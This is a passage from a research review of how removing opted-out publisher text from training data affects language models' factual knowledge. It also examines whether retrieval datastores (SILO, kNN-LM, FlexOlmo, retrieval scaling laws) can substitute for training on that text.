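An experiment with Persian text shows that what is removed from training data matters much more than how much is removed. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on 60 billion tokens of Persian, removing different sentences in each run. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with four plausible wrong answers beside each right one.

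| Persian text removed | Share of the text | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences unrelated to the 500 facts | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Every sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |

The English model scored 26.0% before it had seen any Persian, so the last removal eliminated more than two thirds of what the Persian text had added. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm. We can therefore infer almost nothing about which facts a model loses from the fact that opt-outs removed 8% of FineWeb-Edu.

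The third row shows how redundancy in the training data helps a model learn a fact. When Oji and colleagues deleted only the sentences that stated a fact outright, the model still did much better than when they deleted every mention of the subject, probably because it could infer the fact from neighbouring sentences. Opt-outs seldom remove every mention of a subject unless the only site that has covered it refuses training.

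### How often a model must see a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question in several quizzes. Models of up to 176 billion parameters were more accurate on questions with more such documents. The study estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few of them.

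That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia. The best models that Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded nearly all of the facts, and when they struggled with obscure ones, it was mostly because they failed to recall them. But even an obscure fact from Wikipedia may appear on many sites that copy it, which gives a model more chances to learn it than a finding that appears in only one journal article. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) observe that most knowledge in web-scale corpora appears infrequently and that existing evaluations make it hard to see how models handle it.

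A short calculation shows how this happens. Recall rises roughly in line with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, as described earlier. If a fact appears n times,

recall ≈ α + β · log₁₀(n),

where β is the gain from a tenfold increase in mentions. Removing a share r of the mentions lowers recall by β · log₁₀(1/(1 − r)), whatever n was to begin with. Take β to be 15 percentage points, an invented but not outlandish figure. Losing 8% of the mentions then costs half a point. Losing two thirds of them costs about seven points. If every mention goes, the formula no longer applies, and the model has to infer the answer or guess.

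Most benchmark questions concern facts that many sites repeat, so opt-outs lower scores by about half a point. Finding the larger losses would require a test focused on facts found mainly on a few refusing sites, and none of the ten general benchmarks has that focus.

Copies in another language are a weak substitute. In the Persian experiment, Oji and colleagues deleted every Persian mention of a subject, but the model could still draw on its English training. For globally famous subjects, it gave correct answers in Persian for 41.5% of the facts it knew in English. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, the figure was 25.0%, about what the English model got without any Persian. Half of the subjects from the Persian-speaking world appeared fewer than about 300 times in the English text, while the typical famous subject appeared 196,000 times. A small country's newspapers may therefore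 be much harder to replace than the New York Times.

### Larger models

In Norway, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues tested larger models, with 7 billion parameters, for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024). A model trained on data that included books and newspapers controlled by publishers scored 6.73% higher across 28 Norwegian-language tasks than a model trained without them. Extra training on newspapers alone raised the second model's score by 6.37%, while extra training on fiction lowered it by 1.40%.

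Newspapers helped a good deal in Norwegian, although removing them had done almost no harm in English. The Norwegian publishers' text made up a far larger share of the data, about 26 billion of 82 billion words, and fewer other sites probably carried the same material. The tasks also included summarising and translating, so not all of the gain was in factual knowledge.

The benefit nearly vanished when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training from scratch. They suggest that a model already trained on a great deal of text may gain little from more text of any kind, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have contained similar material. In the second case, both models in the comparison would have been trained on such text.

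Commercial models, too, may well have learned from text that publishers never meant them to have. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's models could pick out original paragraphs from the paywalled parts of O'Reilly Media's technical books when each was shown with three paraphrases. OpenAI had no licence for the books. If GPT-4o had trained on the books published before its data cutoff, it should recognise those more often than later ones, and it did. A randomly chosen earlier book had an 82% chance of scoring higher than a later one, where 50% would mean no difference. The test covered only 24 books, and Rosenblat and colleagues call the results preliminary.

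GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff date, scored 56%. If both models trained on the same books, the larger one retained more of them. Experiments on small models would then be a poor guide to large ones, because a model that retains little of a page loses little when that page is left out of training. Fan and colleagues give this as a limitation of their work.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) indirectly supports the idea that the gap grows with scale. With enough computing power, models trained on an unfiltered pool of web text beat models trained on any filtered version of it. But those filters selected for quality and removed about half the text or more, so the result may not carry over to an 8% cut made by following robots.txt.

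Scale could also narrow the gap, because a large model needs fewer repetitions to learn a fact and so can learn more from the copies that remain. On Pinocchio, Fan and colleagues found smaller gaps after 1.7 trillion tokens than after 100 billion. Both effects could occur at once, with a larger model losing less on facts that have a few surviving copies and more on facts that have none, which a small model would not have learned even with the refusing sources included.

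Results from the largest recent models that honour opt-outs do not show how much a model loses by excluding refusing sources. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers also apply new opt-outs to old crawls. On a set of knowledge tests, the smaller base model averaged 43.5%, slightly above the 42.1% of Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. The larger one averaged 47.3%, below the 51.5% of OLMo 3, an open model with less than half as many parameters. Neither comparison isolates the effect of honouring opt-outs, because the models differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model with the excluded pages added, and no developer appears to have published such a pair at the scale of a leading commercial model. The tests also consist largely of exam questions, with some on reading comprehension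 and common misconceptions, so a model could do well on them without having been trained on newspapers.

The near-zero average also reflects the web as it was in January 2025, when refusals were concentrated among large sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) summarises a 2024 audit that found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three AI corpora, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains. Fan and colleagues suspect that the many small publishers who had not refused made up for the large ones who had. Their simulation removed only the news publishers on one list and kept the blogs and other small sites that repeat the news. The new shared signal lets those sites refuse every participating company in two lines.

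## Putting the excluded text in a searchable store instead

The experiments described so far removed sources from a model's training data without providing a substitute. Min and colleagues removed far more text but let the model look it up. Their system SILO, introduced earlier, combines a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on permissive text with a datastore containing the restricted text. This experiment comes closer than any other to testing the replacement claim.

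### A model that had read almost no news

Min and colleagues collected 228 billion tokens that they considered low-risk and sorted them by licence. For the main experiments they used the two least restrictive categories, public-domain text and material under permissive software licences, totalling 99.6 billion tokens. Program code made up 59% of this, legal documents 27%, books (mostly old enough to be out of copyright) 3%, and news 0.2%. They left out Wikipedia because its licence requires credit to the source, and it is unclear how a model could credit the text it was trained on.

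On the kinds of text it was trained on, SILO without its datastore did about as well as Pythia, a comparison model trained mostly on restricted text. Its perplexity on court opinions was 5.7, against Pythia's 5.6, and it did slightly better than Pythia on out-of-copyright books. It did much worse on news (23.3 against 12.0) and emails (13.2 against 6.9). The fewer words and word pairs a kind of text shared with SILO's training data, the further SILO fell behind. Adding text that requires attribution, including Wikipedia, to the training data cut perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 20.3 to 11.3, but on news only from 23.3 to 21.2.

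This exclusion is much stricter than the opt-outs that removed 8% of tokens from FineWeb-Edu. SILO's training data lacked nearly all modern journalism, not just work from publishers who object. Permissive text is also easier to find than in 2023. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, so anyone repeating the experiment could probably start from a better model.

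### Blending in the next words of similar contexts

Min and colleagues tried two ways of using the datastore. The more successful one, kNN-LM, comes from *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019). "kNN" stands for "k nearest neighbours".

To prepare the store, a program runs the trained model over all the text once, without changing the model's weights. For each token, it saves the token and the list of numbers the model uses to represent everything before it. A store of a billion tokens produces a billion of these pairs.

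When the model has to predict the next token of a new text, the system takes the list of numbers for the text so far and finds the k saved lists that are closest to it. It then checks which token came next in each of those places. A neighbour at distance d gets a weight of e⁻ᵈ, so closer neighbours count for more. Adding up the weights for each token and dividing by the total gives a probability distribution, p_kNN, which the system blends with the model's own distribution, p_LM:

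p(token) = λ · p_kNN(token) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(token)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the store counts. (Min and colleagues print the formula the other way round, with λ on the model's share.)

Suppose a model trained mostly on older pages has to continue the sentence "To prevent a first heart attack, adults over 60 should". It gives "take" a probability of 0.5 and "avoid" 0.1. The three nearest contexts in the store continue with "avoid" at distance 1, "avoid" at distance 2 and "take" at distance 2. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so p_kNN is 0.79 for "avoid" and 0.21 for "take".

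| Invented example | "avoid" | "take" |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Store alone | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Blend with λ = 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Blend with λ = 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

With λ at 0.25, the model would still most likely tell the woman to take the tablets, even though the perplexity on the right word, "avoid", falls from 10 to 3.7. "Avoid" becomes the most likely word only when λ is above about 0.41. In their tests, Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best when the store held the same kind of text as the training data, and 0.65 when it held a different kind.

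"Generalization through Memorization" tested whether retrieval could substitute for training four years before SILO. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59 on articles it had not seen. Training on nearly 3 billion tokens lowered it to 15.17. Keeping the small training set and putting the 3 billion tokens in the store lowered it to 13.73, so here retrieving the text worked better than training on it.

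The result was different for books. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 when it had a store of books. A model trained on books reached 11.89 without a store and 10.89 with one. A store seems to work very well for more text of a kind the model already handles, but only moderately well for an unfamiliar kind. An ordinary opt-out looks more like the familiar case, since a model that loses one newspaper has still trained on many others. SILO's situation is closer to the unfamiliar case, which makes it a hard test.

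### Placing a passage in the prompt

The other method puts retrieved text into the prompt, as most assistants do. Min and colleagues followed *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023). The system splits the store into overlapping blocks of 1,024 tokens and scores each block against the text so far using BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. It puts the highest-scoring block in front of that text, and the model predicts the next token as usual.

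kNN-LM uses the store to change the model's output probabilities directly, whereas a passage in the prompt can help only through how the model processes it. But adding passages to the prompt works with any model that accepts text, including one whose internal values are not public.

Min and colleagues used a basic version of the method that supplies one passage, while real assistants supply several. Ram and colleagues improved results further by having a language model choose among the blocks that BM25 ranked highest. When Min and colleagues ran SILO on each of the ten best blocks separately and averaged the predictions, its perplexity on one set of news articles fell from 14.8 to 13.5, but this took ten times as long. Pasting in two half-length blocks made the result worse.

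### How much of the gap closed

The researchers tested SILO on eight kinds of text. For each kind, they built a store from other documents in the same collection. When predicting a news article, for example, SILO could retrieve text from 382 million tokens of other news.

| Perplexity (lower is better) | SILO alone | With kNN-LM | With a passage in the prompt | Pythia alone | Gap closed by kNN-LM |
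|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
| Program code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Research grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 | 52% |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 | 28% |
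| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 | 91% |

The two models differed by an average of 7.7 points (19.0 − 11.3). Using the store with kNN-LM closed 7.0 points of that gap (19.0 − 12.0), or 91%. Putting the passage in the prompt closed 2.1 points (19.0 − 16.9), or 27%.

The 91% slightly overstates how much of the gap the store closes. SILO with its store overtook Pythia on clinical notes, news and emails, and the average lets this surplus offset the shortfall on books and Wikipedia. But a high score on clinical notes does very little for a developer worried about losing books. If each kind of text is capped at closing its full gap, the share closed drops to about 72%.

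News probably gained so much more than books partly because news stories repeat text from one another, which novels seldom do. Min and colleagues print some of the closest matches their system found. For a news story that quotes a wrestler's complaint about a television programme, the match was another story with the same quotation, and the model only had to continue it. For an email, the match was an earlier email with the same forwarding header.

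Two studies of RETRO, a related kind of model trained to use retrieved passages, support this explanation. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly all of the improvement from retrieval came from test tokens that continued a run of words also found in a retrieved passage. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports a perplexity of 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with retrieval by similarity of meaning, and 8.95 with retrieval by shared words.

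So the store lowers perplexity in good part by supplying phrases for the model to copy. This is of some use, because copying is also how a model gets a name or a dose right. But the woman who asks about aspirin will not word her question like a journal article, and these experiments give little evidence of whether she would get the right advice.

SILO's researchers also picked the right store in advance for each kind of text, an advantage that an assistant lacks. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) shows that the wrong store can make a model's predictions worse. On Wikipedia text, a store drawn mainly from news and Wikipedia lowered the perplexity of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 10.63 to 9.74, while a store of mathematics textbooks raised it to 11.33.

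### When the comparison model also gets a store

SILO fell just short of the weak test on average perplexity, and failed the strong one because Pythia improved with a store too. The results for putting retrieved passages in the prompt are more useful here, because assistants use that method. On a validation set of news articles, adding a passage lowered SILO's perplexity from 21.3 to 14.8 and Pythia's from 10.9 to 8.2. SILO's perplexity was 1.95 times Pythia's before retrieval and 1.80 times afterwards. On emails, the ratio fell from 1.88 to 1.76. Retrieval therefore did little to make up for the difference in the models' training.

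Min and colleagues also looked for the source of the remaining gap under kNN-LM by having Pythia do one of SILO's two jobs at a time. Results improved only a little when Pythia computed the lists of numbers used for the search, but a lot when it supplied the model's own predictions, p_LM. SILO could therefore find similar contexts in kinds of text it had hardly trained on, but its own predictions of such text were poor. This would also explain why passages in the prompt helped SILO so little, since that method depends entirely on the model's ability to read them. In the earlier arithmetic, leaving a whole kind of text out of training seems to lower u, the accuracy with the source in the prompt, as well as w.

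Perplexity fell steadily with each doubling of the store, and Min and colleagues thought that a larger store might let SILO catch up on the remaining kinds of text. Singh and colleagues have since fitted scaling laws for the trade-off between stored text and training text.

### Ten classification tasks

Besides measuring perplexity, Min and colleagues tested SILO and Pythia on ten classification tasks, such as naming the topic of a news story or judging whether a review is favourable. SILO alone averaged 57.0% correct. With kNN-LM it averaged 71.1%, slightly above Pythia's 70.8%, so it passed the weak test on this measure. Pythia had no store in this comparison, so the results don't show whether SILO would pass the strong test.

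These tasks don't test factual knowledge, though. To classify a review, the system appends the words "It was" and compares how likely words like "great" and "terrible" are to come next. For five of the ten tasks, the store was a collection of film reviews, where many similar sentences end in such words. SILO alone scored only 55% to 57% on the three film-review tasks, where guessing would get about half right, so examples of how people praise and condemn films could help it a lot. The task that depends most on reasoning is textual entailment, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the store lowered SILO's score slightly, from 56.0% to 55.2%.

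### The limits of kNN-LM

Later work gives more reason to doubt that a lower perplexity from kNN-LM means better answers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, had a small model continue Wikipedia articles with and without a store. The store lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.8 to 12.6, but three professional editors preferred the continuations written without it 51% of the time. The names of people and places in the continuations also matched the real articles no better with the store than without it.

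Wang and colleagues found that retrieval improved the prediction of only 42% of tokens. Average prediction improved because large gains on those tokens outweighed small losses on the rest, but someone reading a whole paragraph encounters the losses too. The retrieved neighbours also became less reliable as the text grew longer, probably because the system was searching with words the model had generated.

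Part of the perplexity gain may not come from the store's content. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations recovers 55% of the benefit without retrieving anything. However, the store in that experiment contained the model's own training data, while SILO's held text that was new to the model, so this effect is unlikely to explain as much of SILO's gain.

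A more serious problem is rare facts, which the previous section identified as the most likely to be lost when sources are excluded. Khandelwal and colleagues expected kNN-LM to be especially good at these, and gave examples in which it was. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a store of Wikipedia text. When the right token appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave it a lower probability than the model alone did. The loss was largest for tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. The search usually didn't find the rare token at all. A rare fact doesn't always contain rare tokens, because an obscure finding about aspirin may consist entirely of common words. But names of people, drugs and places often do contain them, and a system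 meant to replace specialist sources needs to get those names right.

Geng and colleagues tested the hope behind SILO most directly. They added stores to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran the models on 22 sets of tasks. As in SILO, perplexity fell on matching text and classification improved a little. On questions that require knowledge or reasoning, the stores mostly made no difference or lowered scores. Llama 2's score on school arithmetic problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general store and to 13.5% with the store of mathematics textbooks.

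Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco. With the store it answered Asda, because a news article in the store had "Supermarket giant" just before that name. When asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the system retrieved only sentences listing *Stargate* cast members and picked one of those actors. Each step of kNN-LM looks for places in the store where similar words came before, and no step combines facts from two different places.

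Better search would help only to a limited extent. Geng and colleagues built stores in which the right answer was always among the neighbours, and tested them with Llama 3, a newer model from Meta.

| Right answer always among the neighbours | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (questions typed into Google) | 112.6 → 8.9 | 23.6 → 46.4 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine two facts) | 158.3 → 8.2 | 25.1 → 49.9 |
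| OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science) | 255.8 → 9.4 | 55.8 → 95.6 |

The perplexity of the right answer fell by more than 90% in all three cases, but the model still scored below 50 on the two tests that required it to write out the answer. As in the invented aspirin example, the right word became much more probable, but often not probable enough for the model to write it.

These failures are limited evidence against retrieval, for two reasons. First, the ordinary stores were small, with at most 610 million tokens, and the models had presumably already learned much of the same material in training. A model that had never trained on the stored text, like SILO, would have more to gain. Second, the failures come from kNN-LM, which mixes in single words at the final step of prediction. A model with a passage in its prompt can at least use the sentence around the word "Asda" to rule it out as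 an answer.

SILO's headline result, closing 91% of the gap, came from a method that is bad at answering questions, so it can't be used to estimate how much retrieved passages help assistants. The method that assistants use closed 27%. That figure likely understates what passages can do now, because today's models are far better at using them than SILO's model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

### Removal, credit and cost

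Regardless of any of this, the datastore has the advantage that a publisher can withdraw its text. To show the effect of withdrawal, Min and colleagues had SILO predict each of the seven Harry Potter novels in turn, with a store of books that either included the other six or left out the whole series.

| | Average perplexity on the novels |
|---|---|
| SILO alone | 17.4 |
| With other books in the store | 16.5 |
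| With the other six novels as well | 12.9 |
| Pythia alone | 10.1 |

Deleting the series from the store removed most of the benefit without any retraining. Pythia's lead is hard to interpret because the novels came from a collection in its training data, so it had probably trained on the book it was predicting.

The same design can show where a prediction came from. After the words "mass breakout from" in the sixth novel, SILO gives a high probability to "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, and the system can identify the sentence in the fourth novel that supplied the word. Min and colleagues suggest that owners could get credit or payment each time their text contributes to a prediction. They also foresaw that some owners would permit use in a datastore more readily than use in training, a choice publishers now express through separate controls.

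Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a searchable store doesn't settle the legal question. An operator may still need permission to hold copyrighted text in the store, and the system can copy that text into its output. They also point out that retrieval can make the source text more directly accessible than training does.

kNN-LM is also expensive. On the researchers' machine, the model alone processed 1,829 tokens a second. With a store of 410 million tokens, it managed 479 a second with a passage in the prompt and only 32 with kNN-LM. The machine had slow disks, which exaggerates the difference. Storage is a burden as well, and in the experiments by Geng and colleagues 2.2 gigabytes of text took up 44 gigabytes of memory. It isn't surprising that commercial assistants paste in passages instead.

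### Training on the text but keeping it separable

If a store is attractive because owners can withdraw their text, perhaps a model could train on that text and still let them withdraw it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), five of whom had also worked on SILO, built such a model, *FlexOlmo*. It is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers each contain several parallel modules (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data, but FlexOlmo assigns each expert to one owner's data.

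The developer first trains a public model, in this case one with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Each data owner freezes a copy and trains one additional expert alongside it on their own text. Because every new expert learns to work with the same frozen model, the developer can later combine experts that have never trained together. The owner hands over the expert and a list of numbers that the router uses to select tokens for it, but never the text. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert.

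Shi and colleagues tested a version of FlexOlmo with experts for mathematics, code and educational text on 24 tasks. It averaged 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained on all the data together with twice the computing power, averaged 51.5. Training the experts separately therefore kept about three quarters of the gain from unrestricted training. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo, the ordinary model was trained on only half the data and averaged 46.3, slightly less than FlexOlmo.

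A larger version of FlexOlmo had seven private experts, including one for news. The researchers had removed news from the public model's training data, and that model scored 76.0 on writing news articles, while the full FlexOlmo scored 80.7. In mathematics, the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. Deleting the news expert lowered the news score and hardly affected the other tasks. The small gain in news fits the small losses that Fan and colleagues found when they removed news sites from English training data, though neither test is a good measure of knowledge of particular events.

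Training on private documents separately doesn't keep them completely private. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 private mathematics documents and tried ten times to make it produce the rest. They succeeded for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on them. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that FlexOlmo's initial router values are an average over the owner's documents and so reveal something about them. It proposes mixing in public text to obscure this information. Other successors aim to make the experts cheaper or easier to create. *FlexMoRE* (2026) uses much smaller experts, and *EMO* (2026) describes a model whose experts come to specialise by subject during ordinary training.

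*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests removal more severely by trying to restore the deleted abilities with further training. Its method, GRAM, trains a shared core and removable modules in a single run. After the researchers deleted a module, restoring its knowledge was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never trained on the data. Methods meant to erase knowledge from an ordinary model after training did not prevent recovery.

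None of these systems helps an assistant use a source whose owner has refused training, because each of them trains on the text. But they could change what owners refuse. A publisher that now refuses because its consent would be permanent might agree to a module that it can later withdraw. The shared opt-out signal cannot express such a condition, so the publisher would have to negotiate it with each developer.

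## How much training a retrieved token replaces

SILO tested one division of text between training and storage, while Singh and colleagues tested several. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, a public corpus, and gave each model datastores of up to 20 billion tokens. Some datastores held text from the model's training data, and others held text it had never trained on. They tested the models on nine benchmarks, which mostly covered school science, common sense and short factual questions.

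### A scaling law with retrieval in it

The main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, calculated per character. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore, all in billions. Without retrieval, the loss L follows a formula that researchers have used for years:

L(N, D) = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀

The first term is the loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from limited training text, and it shrinks as D grows. L₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit separately for each benchmark.

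Singh and colleagues subtract a fourth term for the benefit of retrieval:

L(N, D, R) = L(N, D) − C·N^(−δ)·(D/10N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + η·R)

C sets the overall size of the benefit. The logarithm makes the benefit grow more slowly as the store gets larger, and η sets how soon that growth begins. The factors in the middle let the benefit depend on the model. Smaller models gain more from retrieval if δ is positive, as do models with less training per parameter if ζ is positive.

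Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, δ was 0.604 and ζ was 0.258, so a model a tenth of the size, with the same training per parameter, would gain about four times as much from retrieval (10^0.604). Ten times as much training would cut a model's gain by about 45%.

The law's predictions were off by 6.3% on average for combinations of model size and training length that were not used to fit it. A simpler law that gave every model the same benefit was off by 7.0%, so letting the benefit vary improves the predictions only modestly. The value of η is uncertain because the best fit always used the highest value the researchers allowed.

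### The substitution rate

The law makes it possible to express the benefit of a datastore in training tokens. Take the loss that a model reaches with retrieval, and ask how much text the same model would have needed in training to reach that loss without retrieval. Solving the first formula for D gives the answer:

D_eff = ((L_with retrieval − L₀ − A·N^(−α)) / B)^(−1/β)

The substitution rate σ is the number of training tokens that each stored token replaces:

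σ = (D_eff − D) / R

Suppose a model trained on 10 billion tokens, with a retrieval store of 1 billion, does as well as if it had trained on 14 billion. Then σ = (14 − 10)/1 = 4.

Suppose a developer has 11 billion tokens of text, 1 billion of which come from sites that refuse training. The developer trains a model on the other 10 billion and puts that 1 billion in the retrieval store. The system matches a model trained on all 11 billion tokens without retrieval if D_eff is 11, which means σ is 1. Any σ above 1 passes the weak test of the replacement claim, at least as measured by the perplexity of correct answers.

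Singh and colleagues found that retrieval became an efficient replacement for training once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4). Developers now train far past that point. OLMo 2, the open model whose design Singh and colleagues used, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, according to figures from Gottesman and colleagues. That is roughly 4,000 tokens per parameter for its one-billion-parameter version.

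A high σ can mean either that retrieval helps a lot or that further training hardly helps. In an invented example, B = 1, β = 0.25, and a store of a billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.02. For a model trained on 1 billion tokens, 0.08 billion more training tokens would give the same reduction. A model trained on 100 billion would need about 30 billion more, because the training curve is much flatter there. So σ rises from 0.08 to about 30, although retrieval lowers the loss of both models equally.

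The rate also varies enormously between benchmarks.

| σ by training tokens per parameter | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.23 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.06 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.20 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.32 | 6.1 | −10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 678 | 1,217 | 1,951 |

CommonsenseQA's rates are so high because more training text barely improves its score. Its β without retrieval is 0.087, so doubling the text shrinks the second term of the formula by only 6%. Retrieval lowered the loss on OpenBookQA too, so the negative figure there does not mean that retrieval did harm. D_eff comes from the fitted curve rather than the measured results without retrieval, so an imperfect fit can put it below D. The rates vary so much that "one stored token replaces four training tokens" could be true of one kind of question and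 badly wrong for another.

σ also doesn't measure money. Singh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to index the stored text. Indexing the largest store took about a quarter of the computation needed to train the 3-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, indexing its much smaller store took almost 12 times as much computation as training. Retrieval also makes each answer more expensive, because the model has to read the passages. By their estimates, a million questions would add about 2% to the cost of training the largest model, so a billion would cost over 20 times as much as the training. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of such studies, Emadi (2026) warns against treating these token rates as a full comparison of costs.

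### The first part of the store does most of the work

A store with one token per parameter, such as a billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, achieved a median of 91% of the largest gain. Making the store up to 20 times larger added little.

So σ depends heavily on the size of the store. If a store of 1 billion tokens is worth 4 billion training tokens, a store of 20 billion might be worth about 4.4 billion, and σ would fall from 4 to 0.22. A rate measured on a small store is therefore a poor guide to the value of adding one more publisher to a large store.

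Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, found a similar pattern with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They divided 264 million web documents into 12 equal parts and looked at questions from Natural Questions that a model got wrong without retrieval. With the first part, the models answered 16% to 21% of these questions correctly, and the second added only 3 to 4 points. After about five parts, further gains were too small to distinguish from noise. Larger collections helped because retrieved passages were more likely to contain the answer, not because the models got better at using such passages.

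*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this, because performance kept improving "without obvious saturation" as the store grew to 1.4 trillion tokens. But the paper plots store size on a logarithmic scale, where a fixed gain from every tenfold increase looks like a straight line. With gains of that kind, each added token helps less as the store grows, as in the law that Singh and colleagues fitted. The 2026 experiments also stopped at 20 billion tokens, so their 91% is a share of the largest gain they measured, and a store the size of the web might add more.

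The trillion-token study was the first to test ordinary question answering with a retrieval store that large. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a store of under 100 billion tokens beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without a store on two sets of factual questions. The store helped less on exams that require reasoning.

Shao and colleagues also compared the full store with stores that held only one kind of source. On Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, Wikipedia alone raised the score from 26.6 to 34.6, the same as the full store. PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, raised it only to 26.7. On medical exam questions, the full store raised the score from 36.6 to 39.4, and PubMed alone raised it to 37.8. The value of a stored token therefore depends on whether its source answers the question.

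### Text the model has already seen

If retrieval helped mainly by supplying new information, retrieving text the model had already seen in training should barely help. Singh and colleagues tested this on their three larger models, which have 728 million to 3 billion parameters. They call the improvement from retrieving seen text the "access benefit", and the additional improvement from retrieving unseen text the "novelty premium". As an invented example, suppose an answer's perplexity is 3.0 without retrieval, 2.6 with seen text and 2.5 with unseen text. The access benefit is then 0.4, or 80% of the total gain of 0.5, and the novelty premium is 0.1.

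The measured access benefit was 72% to 92% of the gain from unseen text. The novelty premium was largest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training per parameter increased.

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) provides a check with a larger model, using accuracy instead of perplexity. Its 6.4-billion-parameter model scored 48.7% on the MMLU exam questions without retrieval. When it could retrieve from exactly the text it had trained on, it scored 58.6%. With the full collection, about eight times as much text, it scored 60.6%. So retrieving from text the model had already seen produced 83% of the full collection's gain. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions hardly changed the benefit of retrieval on MMLU, so leaked answers don't explain it.

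These results make sense if models retain little of the text they train on only once. A passage in the prompt can then help almost as much whether or not the model trained on it. This is encouraging for excluded sources, because most of the measured benefit comes from having the text available when the model answers, and an opt-out that still allows retrieval preserves that benefit. A publisher who opts out this way may therefore still be supplying most of what the AI company would get from the text.

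But text that a model hasn't seen can still contain facts it has seen. Singh and colleagues drew both kinds of store from the same web corpus, where many pages repeat the same information. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* shows how much web collections overlap in this respect. Ranking the quiz questions by document count gives much the same order in all five corpora it examined, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A model trained on one part of the web has probably seen many of the facts in another part, so the novelty premium would be small even if new facts were very valuable.

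Some of the gain from retrieval may come from the extra computation a model performs when it has more text to process, rather than from the facts in that text. Emadi distinguishes this effect from new information and from better access to old information. Comparing stores the model saw in training with stores it didn't see helps separate new information from better access. Isolating the effect of extra computation would also require varying the passages, for example by substituting irrelevant ones.

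### Which models gain most

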